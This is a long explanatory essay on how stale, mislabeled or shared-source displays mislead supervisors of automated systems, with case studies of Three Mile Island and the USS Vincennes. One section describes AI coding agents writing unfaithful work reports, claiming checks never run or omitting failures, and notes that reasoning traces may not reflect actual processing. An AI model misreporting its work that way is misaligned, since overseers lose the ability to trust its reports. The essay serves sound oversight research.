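# Whether stale or inconsistent monitoring displays mislead human supervisors of automated systems

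## How a display can misreport the system it shows

A supervisor is a person who watches an automated system and can step in. Most supervisors of automated machinery watch a display instead of the machinery, so they judge the system largely by what the display shows. Reactor operators watch panels and screens in a control room, a ship's officer follows a symbol moving across a chart, and a programmer who has given a job to an AI system reads the message it writes when it finishes. Displays can freeze, lag, contradict each other or the written procedures, and occasionally all show the same false information. Researchers in human factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment, have tried to find out how these faults affect the supervisor's judgement.

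Supervisors cannot safely believe every reading on a display, but checking every reading would make the display pointless. For example, the caretaker of an apartment block may use a gauge on a basement panel to monitor a water tank on the roof. If the tank runs low on one day in a hundred, and the gauge falsely shows it low on one day in a thousand, the caretaker will see about 110 low readings over 10,000 days, of which about 100 are genuine. Believing the gauge is the sensible habit, but a caretaker who always does so will start the pump about ten times when the tank needs no water, because nothing on the panel distinguishes the false readings from the genuine ones.

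Industrial supervisors are in the same position but have far more gauges. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that trust guides people when a system is too complex for them to understand completely. Reactor operators learn to "trust their instrumentation", according to *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a review for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission of how failing instruments affect control-room crews. Few operators are therefore likely to suspect a sensor whose readings make sense.

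### From the equipment to the supervisor's hand

The caretaker's belief about the tank depends on a chain of steps. A sensor, such as a float, turns the height of the water into an electrical signal. The float can stick, or its electronics can drift so that the signal slowly rises while the water level stays the same. Software then converts the signal into litres, compares it with limits and perhaps calculates other values from it. If someone entered the wrong dimensions for the tank, every figure in litres will be wrong even though the sensor works. A cable or network carries the result to the basement, and if that link fails, the caretaker loses as much information as if the sensor had failed. Finally, the panel shows a number beside a label. It can show an old number, or show a correct one beside the wrong label.

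The caretaker then has to notice the reading, work out what it implies about the tank, decide what to do and do it. These are also the four main tasks in the framework that the NRC uses to trace how instrument faults affect human performance. The command travels back through the controls to the pump, and the caretaker learns whether it worked from the same float and the same panel. A faulty reading can therefore prompt a needless action, and it can also hide the result of a correct one. If the float sticks, a caretaker who starts the pump and sees no rise may well decide that the pump has broken.

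A false picture of the situation is also harder to correct than a physical slip. The NRC points out that an operator who understands the plant correctly but presses the wrong button has a good chance of noticing, because the plant does not respond as expected. An operator with a false picture may take a series of wrong actions, each consistent with that picture.

### The main defects

A stale display presents an earlier state of the system as if it were current. Suppose a phone app shows the fuel level in the family car. The owner opens it, the screen refreshes, and the fuel bar shows half a tank. But the car last sent a reading yesterday afternoon, before a teenager drove it to the coast. To judge the reading, the owner needs the data age, which is the time since the car measured its fuel, not the time since the phone redrew the screen. Staleness is hard to spot because a digital system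 that locks up may leave an ordinary number on the screen. Some systems attach a quality flag, a mark showing that a value is old, invalid or unchecked. Without one, the supervisor's only clue is that the number has stopped changing, which is hard to notice in a steady process because current readings hardly change either.

Labels go out of date as well. An electrician might rewire a house so that the switch marked "kitchen" feeds the bathroom, and leave the old card in the fuse box. Every switch still works, but anyone who turns off "kitchen" before unscrewing a kitchen socket is working on a live wire.

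A command indication shows the command sent to equipment, and a state indication shows the equipment's state as measured by a sensor. A display can mislead when it makes a command indication look like a state indication. For example, a garage-door app that displays "closed" as soon as it sends the closing signal will do so even if a broom is holding the door open. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, had the same flaw: it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's measured position.

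Alarm logic is the rule that decides when an alarm sounds, stops or stays suppressed. A freezer might sound an alarm whenever it is warmer than minus 10 degrees, except in the first four hours after someone plugs it in, when it is bound to be warm. That exception is reasonable for a new freezer, but it also applies when the electricity returns after a long power cut. The alarm then stays silent for four hours while food thaws inside, and the owner, hearing nothing, assumes the food is cold.

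Some defects are mismatches between a display and the written instructions for using it. For example, a house-sitter finds a note saying to top up the boiler if the pressure drops below 1. The owner wrote the note for the previous boiler, and the current boiler's panel shows two numbers, marked "CH" and "DHW", without the word "pressure". The note and the panel may each be correct on their own, but the house-sitter still has to guess which number to watch.

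The hardest defect to see from the front of the panel is the shared source, a single sensor or process that feeds several indications, so that they agree even when all are wrong. The NRC illustrates it with a tank, and the caretaker's tank will do. Suppose it has a floor area of 2 square metres, with 50 litres a minute flowing in and 50 flowing out. The panel has a level sensor and a meter on the outlet but no meter on the inlet, so the software calculates the inflow:

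inflow = outflow + (floor area × rate at which the level rises)

Now suppose the level sensor's reading drifts upward by 1 centimetre a minute while the real level stays the same. Over the tank's 2 square metres, that looks like a gain of 20 litres a minute, which the panel adds to the outflow of 50 to show an inflow of 70. The caretaker sees a rising level and an inflow that explains it, but both readings depend on the faulty sensor. A separate meter on the inlet would still read 50, equal to the outflow. Since a tank cannot fill when as much water leaves as enters, the contradiction would reveal the fault. An inconsistent display can therefore be more useful than a consistent one, if the supervisor notices the inconsistency and has time to think about it.

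The NRC uses "directly sensed" for a value that comes from its own sensor, "derived" for a value like the calculated inflow, and "synthetic" only for higher-order values that no sensor could measure directly, such as the overall status of a safety function. Bad data from one sensor can spread to any value the software computes from it.

### What happens to the supervisor

The worst outcome is that the supervisor believes the false display. Whether this leads to a wrong conclusion depends on the fault and on what is actually happening in the tank. The table shows what happens to a caretaker who always believes the gauge. The NRC works through similar combinations for the water level in a reactor.

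| Level gauge | Tank is really low | Tank is really normal |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Right | Right |
| Stuck at a normal reading | Wrong, misses the shortage | Right by luck |
| Stuck at a low reading | Right by luck | Wrong, acts on a shortage that does not exist |
| Stuck at a high reading | Wrong, misses the shortage | Wrong, thinks the tank too full |

A supervisor can reach the right decision by luck from a faulty display, so a correct decision does not show that the display was accurate.

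In other cases the supervisor notices that something is wrong but loses time checking. The caretaker taps the gauge, runs some water to see whether the level falls, then climbs to the roof. The caretaker reaches the correct conclusion, but the residents on the top floor may have run out of water by then. Researchers who record only the final diagnosis would score this as a success, so they also need to record how long it took.

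The damage can also continue after the fault is gone. A caretaker who has once chased a false shortage may start to ignore the outlet meter as well, even though it was never faulty. Lee and See use the word specificity for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system. A caretaker whose trust has low specificity will distrust the whole panel instead of only the float. Researchers detect this by asking supervisors how much they trust the display, or by watching whether they still act on its correct readings.

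A panel that marks every slightly doubtful value will probably keep some supervisors from believing a false one, but it may also lead them to doubt accurate values.

### Overreliance and needless distrust

Overreliance is accepting a system's output or report when it is wrong. The usual definition also includes giving a task to a system that shouldn't have it, as in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The opposite error is needless distrust, which researchers mostly call underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as rejecting correct advice. Older terms for the two errors are misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 article popularized the terms, define misuse as overreliance that can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions.

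Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A busy caretaker who doesn't much trust a gauge may still act on it because nobody has time to climb to the roof and check. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust when it falls short of them.

The definition of overreliance depends on whether the output was wrong, which makes it a harsh standard. A caretaker who believes a gauge that is nearly always right overrelies on it the one time it is wrong, even if believing it was the best available policy. A high rate of accepted false readings does not by itself show that the supervisors were careless, because they may have had no better information.

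### Accidents and comparisons

Much of what people believe about misleading displays comes from accident investigations. Investigators can establish that a gauge was stuck, what the crew could see, and often what they later said they thought. They have more difficulty establishing how much the gauge changed the crew's judgement, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done with a working one. The crew may also have been tired, short of staff, or following a bad procedure, which makes the gauge's effect hard to separate from the others.

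Suppose 20 crews face an emergency with a false gauge and 12 misjudge it, while 8 of 20 similar crews misjudge the same emergency with an accurate gauge. The false gauge has raised the rate of misjudgement from 40 to 60 per cent. On these numbers, about two thirds of the 12 crews might have misjudged the emergency anyway, so an investigator who studies only one of them may wrongly blame the gauge for the whole error. Accidents are also a skewed sample, because inquiries seldom examine crews that notice a frozen screen and work around it.

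Research on AI advice can compare the same person's decisions before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a measure that counts overreliance only when someone first decides correctly, then changes the decision after receiving wrong advice. This comparison is harder to make with instruments, because a control room supervisor usually has no opinion about the water level before reading the gauge. Experimenters therefore mostly compare groups, or the same people with and without a fault.

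The NRC warns that many experiments test students with little training on simple simulations with a handful of sensors, whereas a real plant has hundreds. Laboratory tasks also lack the stress, fatigue and rotating shifts of the job. Reports from operating plants are usually closer to the conditions that matter, but they need critical reading before anyone generalises from them. An accident is good evidence that a defect can occur in a working system and that trained people can miss it, but measuring the size of the effect requires a comparison.

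### Logs, self-reports and reasoning traces

An AI agent is an automated system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A coding agent, for instance, edits files and runs commands for a software developer. Developers often hand over a task and later read the agent's report on it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that this report often becomes the primary account of the work, both for the developer and for any other agent that continues it. The report then serves as the monitoring display.

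*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes several records that an agent leaves. The agent may state a plan before it acts. The surrounding software keeps an execution log of the agent's actions, and at the end the agent writes a self-report of what it did. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares how much a reader can learn about the state of the task from the self-report and from the execution log. This comparison can also reveal omissions, because a self-report can leave out a failed step even when every sentence in it is true.

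Suppose an agent is told to copy 4,000 family photographs to a new disk and reports that it has copied and checked them all. The log shows a copy command that finished without an error, but no command that compares the copies with the originals. The log therefore supports the claim that the photographs were copied, but not that they were checked. Yang and colleagues call a claim about an agent's own work unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the records establish. They add that a gap in the evidence does not prove a claim false. In this case, the copying program may compare the files itself without logging it.

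A log entry showing that the agent issued a command is close to a command indication. The result the command returned is nearer to a gauge reading, but it describes the disk at that moment and can be stale an hour later.

Still, the log is valuable because it and the self-report go wrong for different reasons. A float's reading depends on a physical link to the water, and engineers can list many of the ways that link fails. A self-report has no such link. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the plan, the running commentary and the final summary are all text generated by the same process they describe. Because they share a source, like the level and the calculated inflow on the caretaker's panel, agreement between an agent's plan and its report is weak evidence that the work took place. The log is more independent of the report, like the separate meter on the inlet pipe.

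A reasoning trace is the text that a system produces as its reasoning before or while it acts. The trace is itself an output, so it may not show how the system arrived at its other outputs. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite work in which the stated explanation did not match the actual process. The recorded text may also be a summary of longer reasoning that the supervisor never sees. An execution log can show that an agent's actions differed from the actions stated in its reasoning trace, but it does not record why the agent took them.

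## Indicator lights, tags and labels, 1979 to 1988

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Water had got into the plant's instrument air lines, a set of valves closed, and the pumps that supply the steam generators stopped. In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, which boil a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. With the pumps off, the steam generators removed less heat, and the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened, as designed, to release some of the pressure. About eight seconds after the accident began, the reactor shut itself down. The pressure fell, but the valve stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours before the crew realised, and by then much of the core was probably no longer covered by water.

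Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident for the NRC's inquiry. They built a full-scale model of the control room from 280 photographs of its panels, and the crew on duty that night walked the researchers through what they had done.

### The relief-valve light

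The relief valve had a single red light, which came on when the controls sent the valve a signal to open and went out when they cut the power to signal it to close. A dark light therefore meant only that nothing was commanding the valve to open. But the label beside it read "Light on - RC-RV2 open", so it was natural to assume that a dark light meant the valve had closed, and the operators had learned to read it that way.

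This kind of mistake was known in 1979. The relief-valve light broke two rules in a U.S. military design standard that Malone and colleagues quote. Under the standard, a light going out must not mean "ready" or "complete", and a change on a display must reflect a change in what the equipment is doing, not just the operation of a control.

Three and a half minutes into the accident, the water level in a tank called the pressurizer had risen past its normal upper limit. Malone and colleagues assume that an operator looked at the relief-valve light at about this point, saw that it was dark and ruled the valve out. They state as fact that the crew kept trusting the light for the next 134 minutes.

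The crew used the pressurizer to judge how much water the reactor held. This tank normally contains water with steam above it to cushion changes in pressure. Operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, which would remove the cushion, and that the core was covered as long as there was water in the pressurizer. No instrument measured the level in the core itself. So when emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and the pressurizer kept filling, the crew cut the flow back. Until roughly 100 minutes into the accident, only about 70 gallons a minute of extra water went in on average. The emergency procedure gave a minimum design flow of 250 gallons a minute for each injection line.

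With the relief valve open, the pressure soon fell so far that water elsewhere in the system began to boil. Steam then took up space in the pipes, and the level in the pressurizer no longer measured how much water the reactor held. The level gauge was working, but the operators' rule for interpreting it had stopped being true. An accurate relief-valve light would not have made that rule true again, although the crew would probably have turned to the valve much sooner.

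### Why the crew discounted the other readings

Several other readings pointed to an open valve, and the crew knew most of them about an hour into the accident. For example, the pressure stayed low even though the pumps that top up the system were running normally. But the written procedure for a leak listed low pressure together with a low pressurizer level, and the crew saw low pressure with a high level. They attributed the low pressure to the loss of the steam bubble, which they had never experienced on the training simulator.

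The pipe leading out of the relief valve was also hot, at about 280 degrees Fahrenheit, compared with about 220 for the pipes from the other safety valves. No instrument measured flow in this pipe, so its temperature was the closest thing the crew had at their main panels to an indication of the valve's state. However, because the valve had been leaking before the accident and had opened three seconds after it began, the operators expected a hot pipe whether the valve had stuck open or had just closed. Nobody had told them what temperature was too high, or how quickly the pipe should cool.

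Water from the relief valve ran into a drain tank, and the emergency procedure named the tank's pressure and temperature as primary symptoms of a failed valve. The tank's gauges were on a panel outside the main operating area, so an operator had to leave the controls to read them. There was no chart recorder, so the operator could see the current values but could not tell whether they were rising.

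The drain tank's safety diaphragm eventually burst, and water collected in the sump of the reactor building. The crew later wrongly concluded that the water came from a leak in one of the two steam generators, because its level had kept rising after they shut its control valves. They isolated the generator, and the pressure in the building dropped slightly, which seemed to confirm their theory. The stuck relief valve was actually responsible for both the water and the pressure.

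At 138 minutes the crew finally took the difference between the pipe temperatures as a sign that the relief valve might be leaking. They closed the block valve, a second valve on the same line. Pressure in the building dropped at once, and pressure in the reactor began to rise. Since the crew had known the temperatures for over an hour, they clearly needed both the readings and a reason to doubt the light before they acted.

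For most of the first hour, the shift supervisor and one of the two control room operators were also trying to restore the steam generators and stop a condenser tank from flooding. Malone and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the crew's errors came from poor equipment design, information, procedures and training rather than from deficiencies in the operators. The President's Commission, the main public inquiry, called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, but attributed that action to many of the same defects. The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Neither separates the effect of the light from that of the training and procedures, because the same crew had all three. Simulator researchers later came closer to isolating the effect of a misleading indicator by deliberately giving crews a false relief-valve indication.

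### Tags, labels and blind spots

While the relief valve was stuck open, the crew had a second hidden problem. Emergency pumps had started to replace the water that the steam generators were no longer getting, but valves on the pumps' lines had been left shut before the shift began. The crew noticed after about five minutes and restored the flow after about eight, by which time the steam generators had boiled dry. Operators told the President's Commission that a maintenance tag on the panel covered one of the indicator lights for these valves. Their testimony does not establish how much of the five-minute delay the tag caused.

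Inspectors found many other tags on the panels and many instruments out of calibration. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. With that many lit on an ordinary day, an operator could hardly take a lit alarm as a sign of a new problem.

Malone and colleagues surveyed the panels and found problems that had existed long before the accident. An operator at the fifth percentile of height, standing at the front panels, could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The parts of the panel for the reactor coolant, the pressurizer and the steam side failed 91 per cent of the applicable criteria for displays and 68 per cent of those for labels. The relief line's isolation valve, which could stop the leak, was called the "electromatic relief isolation valve" in the procedures and the "pressurizer relief isolation valve"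 on the panel.

Operators had made about 800 changes to the labels, which shows that they had noticed the defects and tried to fix them. Home-made labels can go out of date like any others. Operators had added several labels to the panel with the relief-valve light and could add a clearer name beside the light, but it still would not measure the valve itself.

Better panels were possible at the time. Malone and colleagues compared Three Mile Island with two other plants from the same period, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, where designers had planned the panels around the operators' work, and judged those panels more effective. In 1977, two years before the accident, the designers of the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey settled their panel layout on a full-scale model with movable magnetic parts, according to a later design review by PSE&G, the utility that owned the plant. These comparisons did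 not measure operators' performance, and nobody gave crews at Calvert Cliffs the Three Mile Island fault to see whether they found the valve faster.

### The new requirements and what they were worth

After the accident, the NRC required control room reviews. According to the NRC's *Control Room Design*, the reviews were meant to help operators prevent or cope with accidents "by improving the information provided to them", and the agency clarified the requirement in NUREG-0737, its list of post-accident actions. The list also called for a console to display the plant's main safety measurements. *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980) gave the industry a method for the reviews. The owners of Three Mile Island examined the control room of the undamaged reactor next door. Their report, GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island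 Unit 1 Control Room* (1980), recommended changes, partly in response to formal objections to the room's design.

Reviewers walked round real panels with a checklist. In May 1982, for instance, a team from the NRC and a national laboratory spent four days at the Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Control Room Design Review/Audit* lists their findings under the headings of NUREG-0700, the agency's review guidelines, which have since been revised. Such a checklist can establish that a label is ambiguous or a gauge is out of sight, but not how often a crew will misjudge the plant as a result.

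Plants also got indicators showing the position of their relief valves, and here the NRC did attach a number to the benefit. Its estimate is in NRC's *PORV and Block Valve Reliability* (PORV stands for pilot-operated relief valve). Operating experience before the accident suggested that operators failed to close the block valve about 29 per cent of the time when they needed to. The analysts assumed that position indicators and better training together would reduce this to 5 per cent. They put the chance that a relief valve sticks after opening at 2 per cent, the chance that the block valve itself fails at 0.5 per cent, and the number of openings at one per reactor per year. The expected number of uncontrolled leaks per reactor per year is then:

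openings × chance of sticking × (chance of operator failure + chance of block valve failure)

With the new figure for operators, the formula gives 1 × 0.02 × (0.05 + 0.005), or 0.0011, which is about one leak in 900 years of running a reactor. The old figure gives 0.0059, or about one in 170 years, so the changes would have cut such leaks by about four fifths.

But the 5 per cent is an assumption that nobody had measured, and it covers indicators and training together, so the effect of the indicator alone can't be isolated. The 29 per cent implies that crews before the accident closed the valve about seven times in ten, so they often coped with a stuck relief valve. That figure doesn't distinguish between plants with a misleading light and plants with a good one, so it can't show how much harm the light did. The analysts also estimated that a block valve that closed automatically, combined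 with better maintenance and testing, would reduce the leaks to 0.00005 per reactor per year. By their estimates, removing the need for an operator to read a display would prevent more leaks than improving the display.

Redesigning a control room could also remove information that nobody had planned to provide. The National Academies chapter *Human-System Interface Design*, by a panel on research needs in nuclear safety, describes mechanical counters that clicked whenever an automatic system moved a piece of equipment. Operators listened to the clicks to follow what the system was doing. Rows of alarm tiles had fixed positions, and operators could take in a pattern at a glance. At least one plant replaced its tiles with a chronological computer list, found that operators could no longer see the pattern, and had to bring the tiles back. Both versions contained the same data, so a reviewer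 who checked only whether each alarm was present and legible would have approved the list.

### The reused track number on the USS Vincennes

A computer assigns the labels on a warship's radar display and can change them within minutes, unlike the labels on a control panel, which stay the same until somebody changes them. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship, but the airliner was climbing.

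The cruiser had Aegis, a computer system that combines radar data, gives each aircraft a track number and controls the ship's missiles. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the airliner was originally track 4474. The computer then matched it to a track from another ship, the frigate Sides, adopted that ship's number, 4131, and gave 4474 to a U.S. Navy jet. Soon after, the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, asked for an update on 4474, meaning the airliner. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

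Aegis had the airliner's altitude right. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, the ship's computer records showed the plane climbing and flying far slower than the 450 knots estimated on the day. Anyone who had looked up 4131 would presumably have seen this. If the Navy's account is correct, the fault lay in the link between the number the captain had in mind and the aircraft on the screen. Such a fault is much harder to notice than a frozen gauge, because every value on the display was current and accurate.

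The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew had misinterpreted the altitude, speed and bearing data from Aegis, partly because of stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described overwrought sailors who misread the radar under the pressure of combat. The crew also had reason to expect a descent. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* recounts that they had already classed the plane as the spearhead of a coordinated attack that included gunboats. A crew expecting a fighter to attack may well see, or report, the movements they expect.

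These two explanations are hard to choose between because they predict the same errors. An attacking F-14 would have been faster and lower than the airliner, and so, apparently, was the jet that had been given the airliner's old track number. The first public statements fit either explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at first that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty found that it was climbing at between 400 and 475. The answer about track 4474 gave a speed of 450 knots, or about 518 miles an hour, so that mistaken answer may have reached Crowe. But a frightened operator could have arrived at a similar speed without any mix-up.

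Still, the reused number can't account for everything. The Vincennes had already sent several radio warnings to the plane before Rogers asked about 4474, so the suspicion came before the wrong answer. Crowe's claim that the plane was outside its usual air corridor was also false, and the answer about 4474 contained nothing about corridors. The most plausible account probably needs both the crew's expectation of an attack and a report that matched it and gave them no reason to check. *The Vincennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, uses Fogarty's unclassified data to examine the swapped track numbers and treats them as one possible explanation among many factors. Crowe likewise cited "a number of contributing factors" when he endorsed Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

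The closest comparison is with the crew of the Sides, who were watching the same plane at the same time. Their radar showed it climbing gradually, and they picked up none of the electronic emissions that an F-14 would give off. Their commander, David Carlson, decided that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture than he did. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* reports that a second frigate had also seen the plane level or rising, and that defence officials responded by stressing that the Vincennes' radar was much more accurate. It may well have been, but that had no bearing on whether its crew were reading the right track.

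The Sides and the Vincennes differed in more than their displays. They had different captains, equipment and jobs, and the crew of the Vincennes believed they were under attack from gunboats. Comparing the two ships therefore can't isolate the effect of the reused track number. To do that, an experimenter would have to put many crews through the same attack and change the number for only half of them.

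## Graphic displays with failed sensors, 1993 to 2006

A traditional control room has almost as many gauges as sensors. Jones, Shaheen and colleagues argue in *Development of Advanced Direct Perception Displays for Nuclear Power Plants* that this arrangement is a poor match for human abilities, because operators have to read separate gauges and work out in their heads how the values fit together. People do this slowly and often get it wrong, especially when the plant is changing fast. The Three Mile Island crew, for example, took more than two hours to connect a low pressure, a hot pipe and a high water level.

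Computer screens let designers do some of this work for the operator by combining many readings into one shape. But a shape that depends on many sensors can mislead the operator when one of them fails.

### What the graphics gain

One of Jones and colleagues' displays is a triangle whose corners stand for reactor pressure, power per foot of fuel, and the margin left before a layer of steam would insulate the fuel. With suitable scales, the triangle has two equal sides when the plant runs normally. If one value moves away from normal, the triangle becomes lopsided, and an operator can see this without remembering that the pressure should be 2,235 pounds per square inch.

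Vicente and Rasmussen call the ordinary gauge a "rote instrument" and argue that designers should replace it with a "smart" one. Their approach, ecological interface design, produces displays that show how readings relate to each other, for example whether the flow of water into a tank matches the flow out.

In the early 1990s Moray and colleagues tested a more ambitious graphic for the NRC, based on the Rankine cycle, the loop that water follows in a steam power station. Pumps raise the water's pressure, heat boils it, the steam drives a turbine, and a condenser turns the steam back into water. The Rankine display joined the readings from 35 sensors into one moving curve. They compared it with ordinary gauges, and with the same gauges plus a graph of pressure against temperature. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators watched nine events, including a loss of cooling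 water, on a desktop computer and had to detect and diagnose what was wrong.

*Evaluation of a Rankine-Cycle Display for Nuclear-Power-Plant Monitoring and Diagnosis* (Vicente, 1996) reports that people detected and diagnosed the events more accurately with the curve than with either set of gauges. According to Jones and colleagues, the professional operators were almost 30 per cent better at diagnosis with the curve, although they had never used it before, but they could not remember specific values. Operators need the number when they compare a pressure with a limit in a written procedure, so Jones and colleagues expected that a plant would also need more detailed displays.

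The participants in that study watched data from earlier simulator runs and did not control anything. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, later tested six licensed crews in a full simulator of their own type of reactor. An expert scored the turbine operators against solutions prepared in advance. The graphics markedly improved their monitoring for events that the plant's procedures did not cover, but made no difference to their other tasks. The graphics therefore helped when operators had no written instructions to follow, which is also when they have the least to compare a strange reading with.

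### One failed sensor out of 35

Two of the nine events in the Rankine study were instrument faults. In one, a steam generator's pressure reading dropped to zero, and in the other, its water level reading drifted down to zero. Moray and colleagues wrote in 1994 that one failed sensor made the shape of the curve "physically meaningless" and extremely hard to interpret, even though the plant was normal. The same failure left 34 usable readings on the ordinary gauges.

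The triangle shows on a small scale how this happens. If only the pressure reading fell to zero, the pressure corner would move to the middle of the base and half the triangle would disappear. The other two corners would still be correct, but to use them an operator would have to ignore the overall shape, which is the reason for having the triangle. Working out which point is wrong is much harder when one curve joins 35 readings.

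Moray and colleagues give good evidence that one sensor failure can distort the graphic. They did not analyse separately how the failures affected people's performance, so their account does not show how many more mistakes people made as a result. An absurd curve may even help, because an operator who sees an impossible shape has reason to suspect the instruments. A false reading that produces a plausible shape is probably more dangerous. Vicente and his co-authors wanted designers to test for this as well, by checking that a failed sensor does not lead operators to diagnose the wrong fault in the plant.

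### Sensor faults that look like plant faults

The NRC describes an experiment in which Reising and Sanderson tested whether people could distinguish a broken sensor from a fault in the equipment. College students ran a simulated pasteurizer, using either an ecological graphic or a conventional diagram of the pipes and instruments. With each display, some students had a full set of sensors, while others had a minimal set and software that calculated the missing values from it. Each of the four groups had 11 students. In some trials the experimenters introduced a fault in either the process or a sensor, and the students had to diagnose it.

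The caretaker's roof tank shows why the number of sensors matters. When its level sensor drifted upward, the calculated inflow rose from 50 to 70 litres a minute although the real flow had not changed. The readings would be the same if the inlet valve had opened too far and was letting in 70 litres a minute. The table compares these two faults with a third, in which the tank is filling but a separate inlet meter has stuck at 50 litres a minute. In all three cases the level reading rises by 1 centimetre a minute and the outflow meter shows 50 litres a minute.

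| What is really happening | Inflow calculated from level | Inflow from a separate meter |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve lets in 70 litres a minute | 70 | 70 |
| Tank is steady, level sensor drifts upward | 70 | 50 |
| Inlet valve lets in 70 litres a minute, inlet meter has stuck | 70 | 50 |

Without an inlet meter, the caretaker cannot tell a drifting sensor from an open valve. The natural response is to close the valve until the panel shows a steady level and equal flows. But the sensor is still drifting upward by 1 centimetre a minute, so the reading will hold steady only if the real level is falling at the same rate. The caretaker will therefore stop at a real inflow of 30 litres, which the panel shows as 50. If the water was a metre deep, the tank will be empty in 100 minutes, while the panel still shows a normal level and balanced flows.

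A separate inlet meter would give the caretaker a reason to climb to the roof before touching the valve. It would not identify the faulty instrument, because a drifting level sensor and a stuck inlet meter produce the same readings. A leak also looks the same as a level sensor drifting downward, because in both cases the level reading falls while the two flow meters agree. The supervisor therefore still has to investigate some faults, even with a full set of sensors.

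Reising and Sanderson's results fit this reasoning. The students with the graphic and a full set of sensors gave the most correct diagnoses and were the only group to get more than half right. The students with the graphic and the minimal sensors did worst, and both groups with the conventional diagram came in between. However, the difference between the two displays with minimal sensors was not statistically significant. There is better support for the finding that having fewer sensors reduced correct diagnoses more with the graphic than with the diagram.

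A likely reason is the way such graphics show a balance. A graphic for the tank might join the inflow to the outflow with a line that is flat when the two are equal and slopes when they differ. If a separate meter measures the inflow, a drifting level sensor produces a rising level beside a flat line, which is easy to notice. When the inflow is calculated instead, the line slopes by just the amount needed to explain the false level, so the graphic makes the wrong explanation easier to see.

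Designers can look for such confusions before they build a display. The NRC describes a method by Kim and Seong (2008), in which an analyst runs accidents and sensor failures on a plant simulator and records the pattern of readings each produces. If a sensor failure and an accident produce very similar patterns, operators may mistake one for the other. The NRC suggests concentrating on the displays and actions that matter most for safety, because checking every display in a modern plant would take considerable effort.

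### When agreement is evidence

A second reading that agrees with the first adds evidence only if it could have disagreed. Suppose the caretaker's tank really starts to overfill on one day in a hundred, and the level sensor falsely shows a rising level on another one day in a hundred. Over 10,000 days the caretaker will see a rising level about 200 times, and about half of those will be false. An inflow calculated from the level will be high on all 200 days, so checking it leaves the chance that the level is really rising at one in two.

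The inlet could also have its own meter, which would correctly show high inflow when the tank is filling but give a false high reading on one day in a hundred, for reasons unrelated to the level sensor. On the 100 days when the level sensor falsely shows a rise, the meter would also read high about once. When both read high, the tank would therefore be filling about 100 times out of 101. The meter is no more reliable than the level sensor, but it helps because the two usually fail on different days.

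Separate instruments are not always independent. Two sensors can fail together if they share a power supply or if the same technician calibrated both wrongly. Several alarms can fail to sound if they depend on one gauge and it sticks, as happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

The supervisor also has to use the independent instrument. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) studied this problem on a simulated control panel in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*. As the title indicates, training left people adapting less well than they could have when one instrument failed but another could still supply the same information. A caretaker who has checked the level gauge every morning for ten years may well keep checking it after the inlet meter has become the better guide.

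### Noisy sensors

Sensors can also become noisy, with readings that jump around the true value. Noise is easier to notice than a slow drift, but it can badly distort calculated values. Suppose the level reading in the caretaker's tank jumps by 2 millimetres between two measurements taken ten seconds apart. That change would worry nobody on a level gauge, but over a floor of 2 square metres it amounts to 4 litres. The calculated inflow therefore jumps by 24 litres a minute, almost half its true value. A graphic built on calculated values can thus become erratic while the ordinary gauges still look fine.

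St-Cyr and Vicente studied sensor noise in a series of experiments that the NRC also reviews. Students used valves, pumps and heaters to bring two simulated water reservoirs to set temperatures and levels. Some saw only the physical equipment and its readings, while others also had graphics showing how the system was working as a whole. In the 2004 experiment, with 20 students, the amount of noise varied randomly from trial to trial and reflected the accuracy of real industrial sensors. In trials with more noise, both groups took longer to reach a steady state and their control was less stable. Noise also changed how students controlled the system, more so among those with the graphics.

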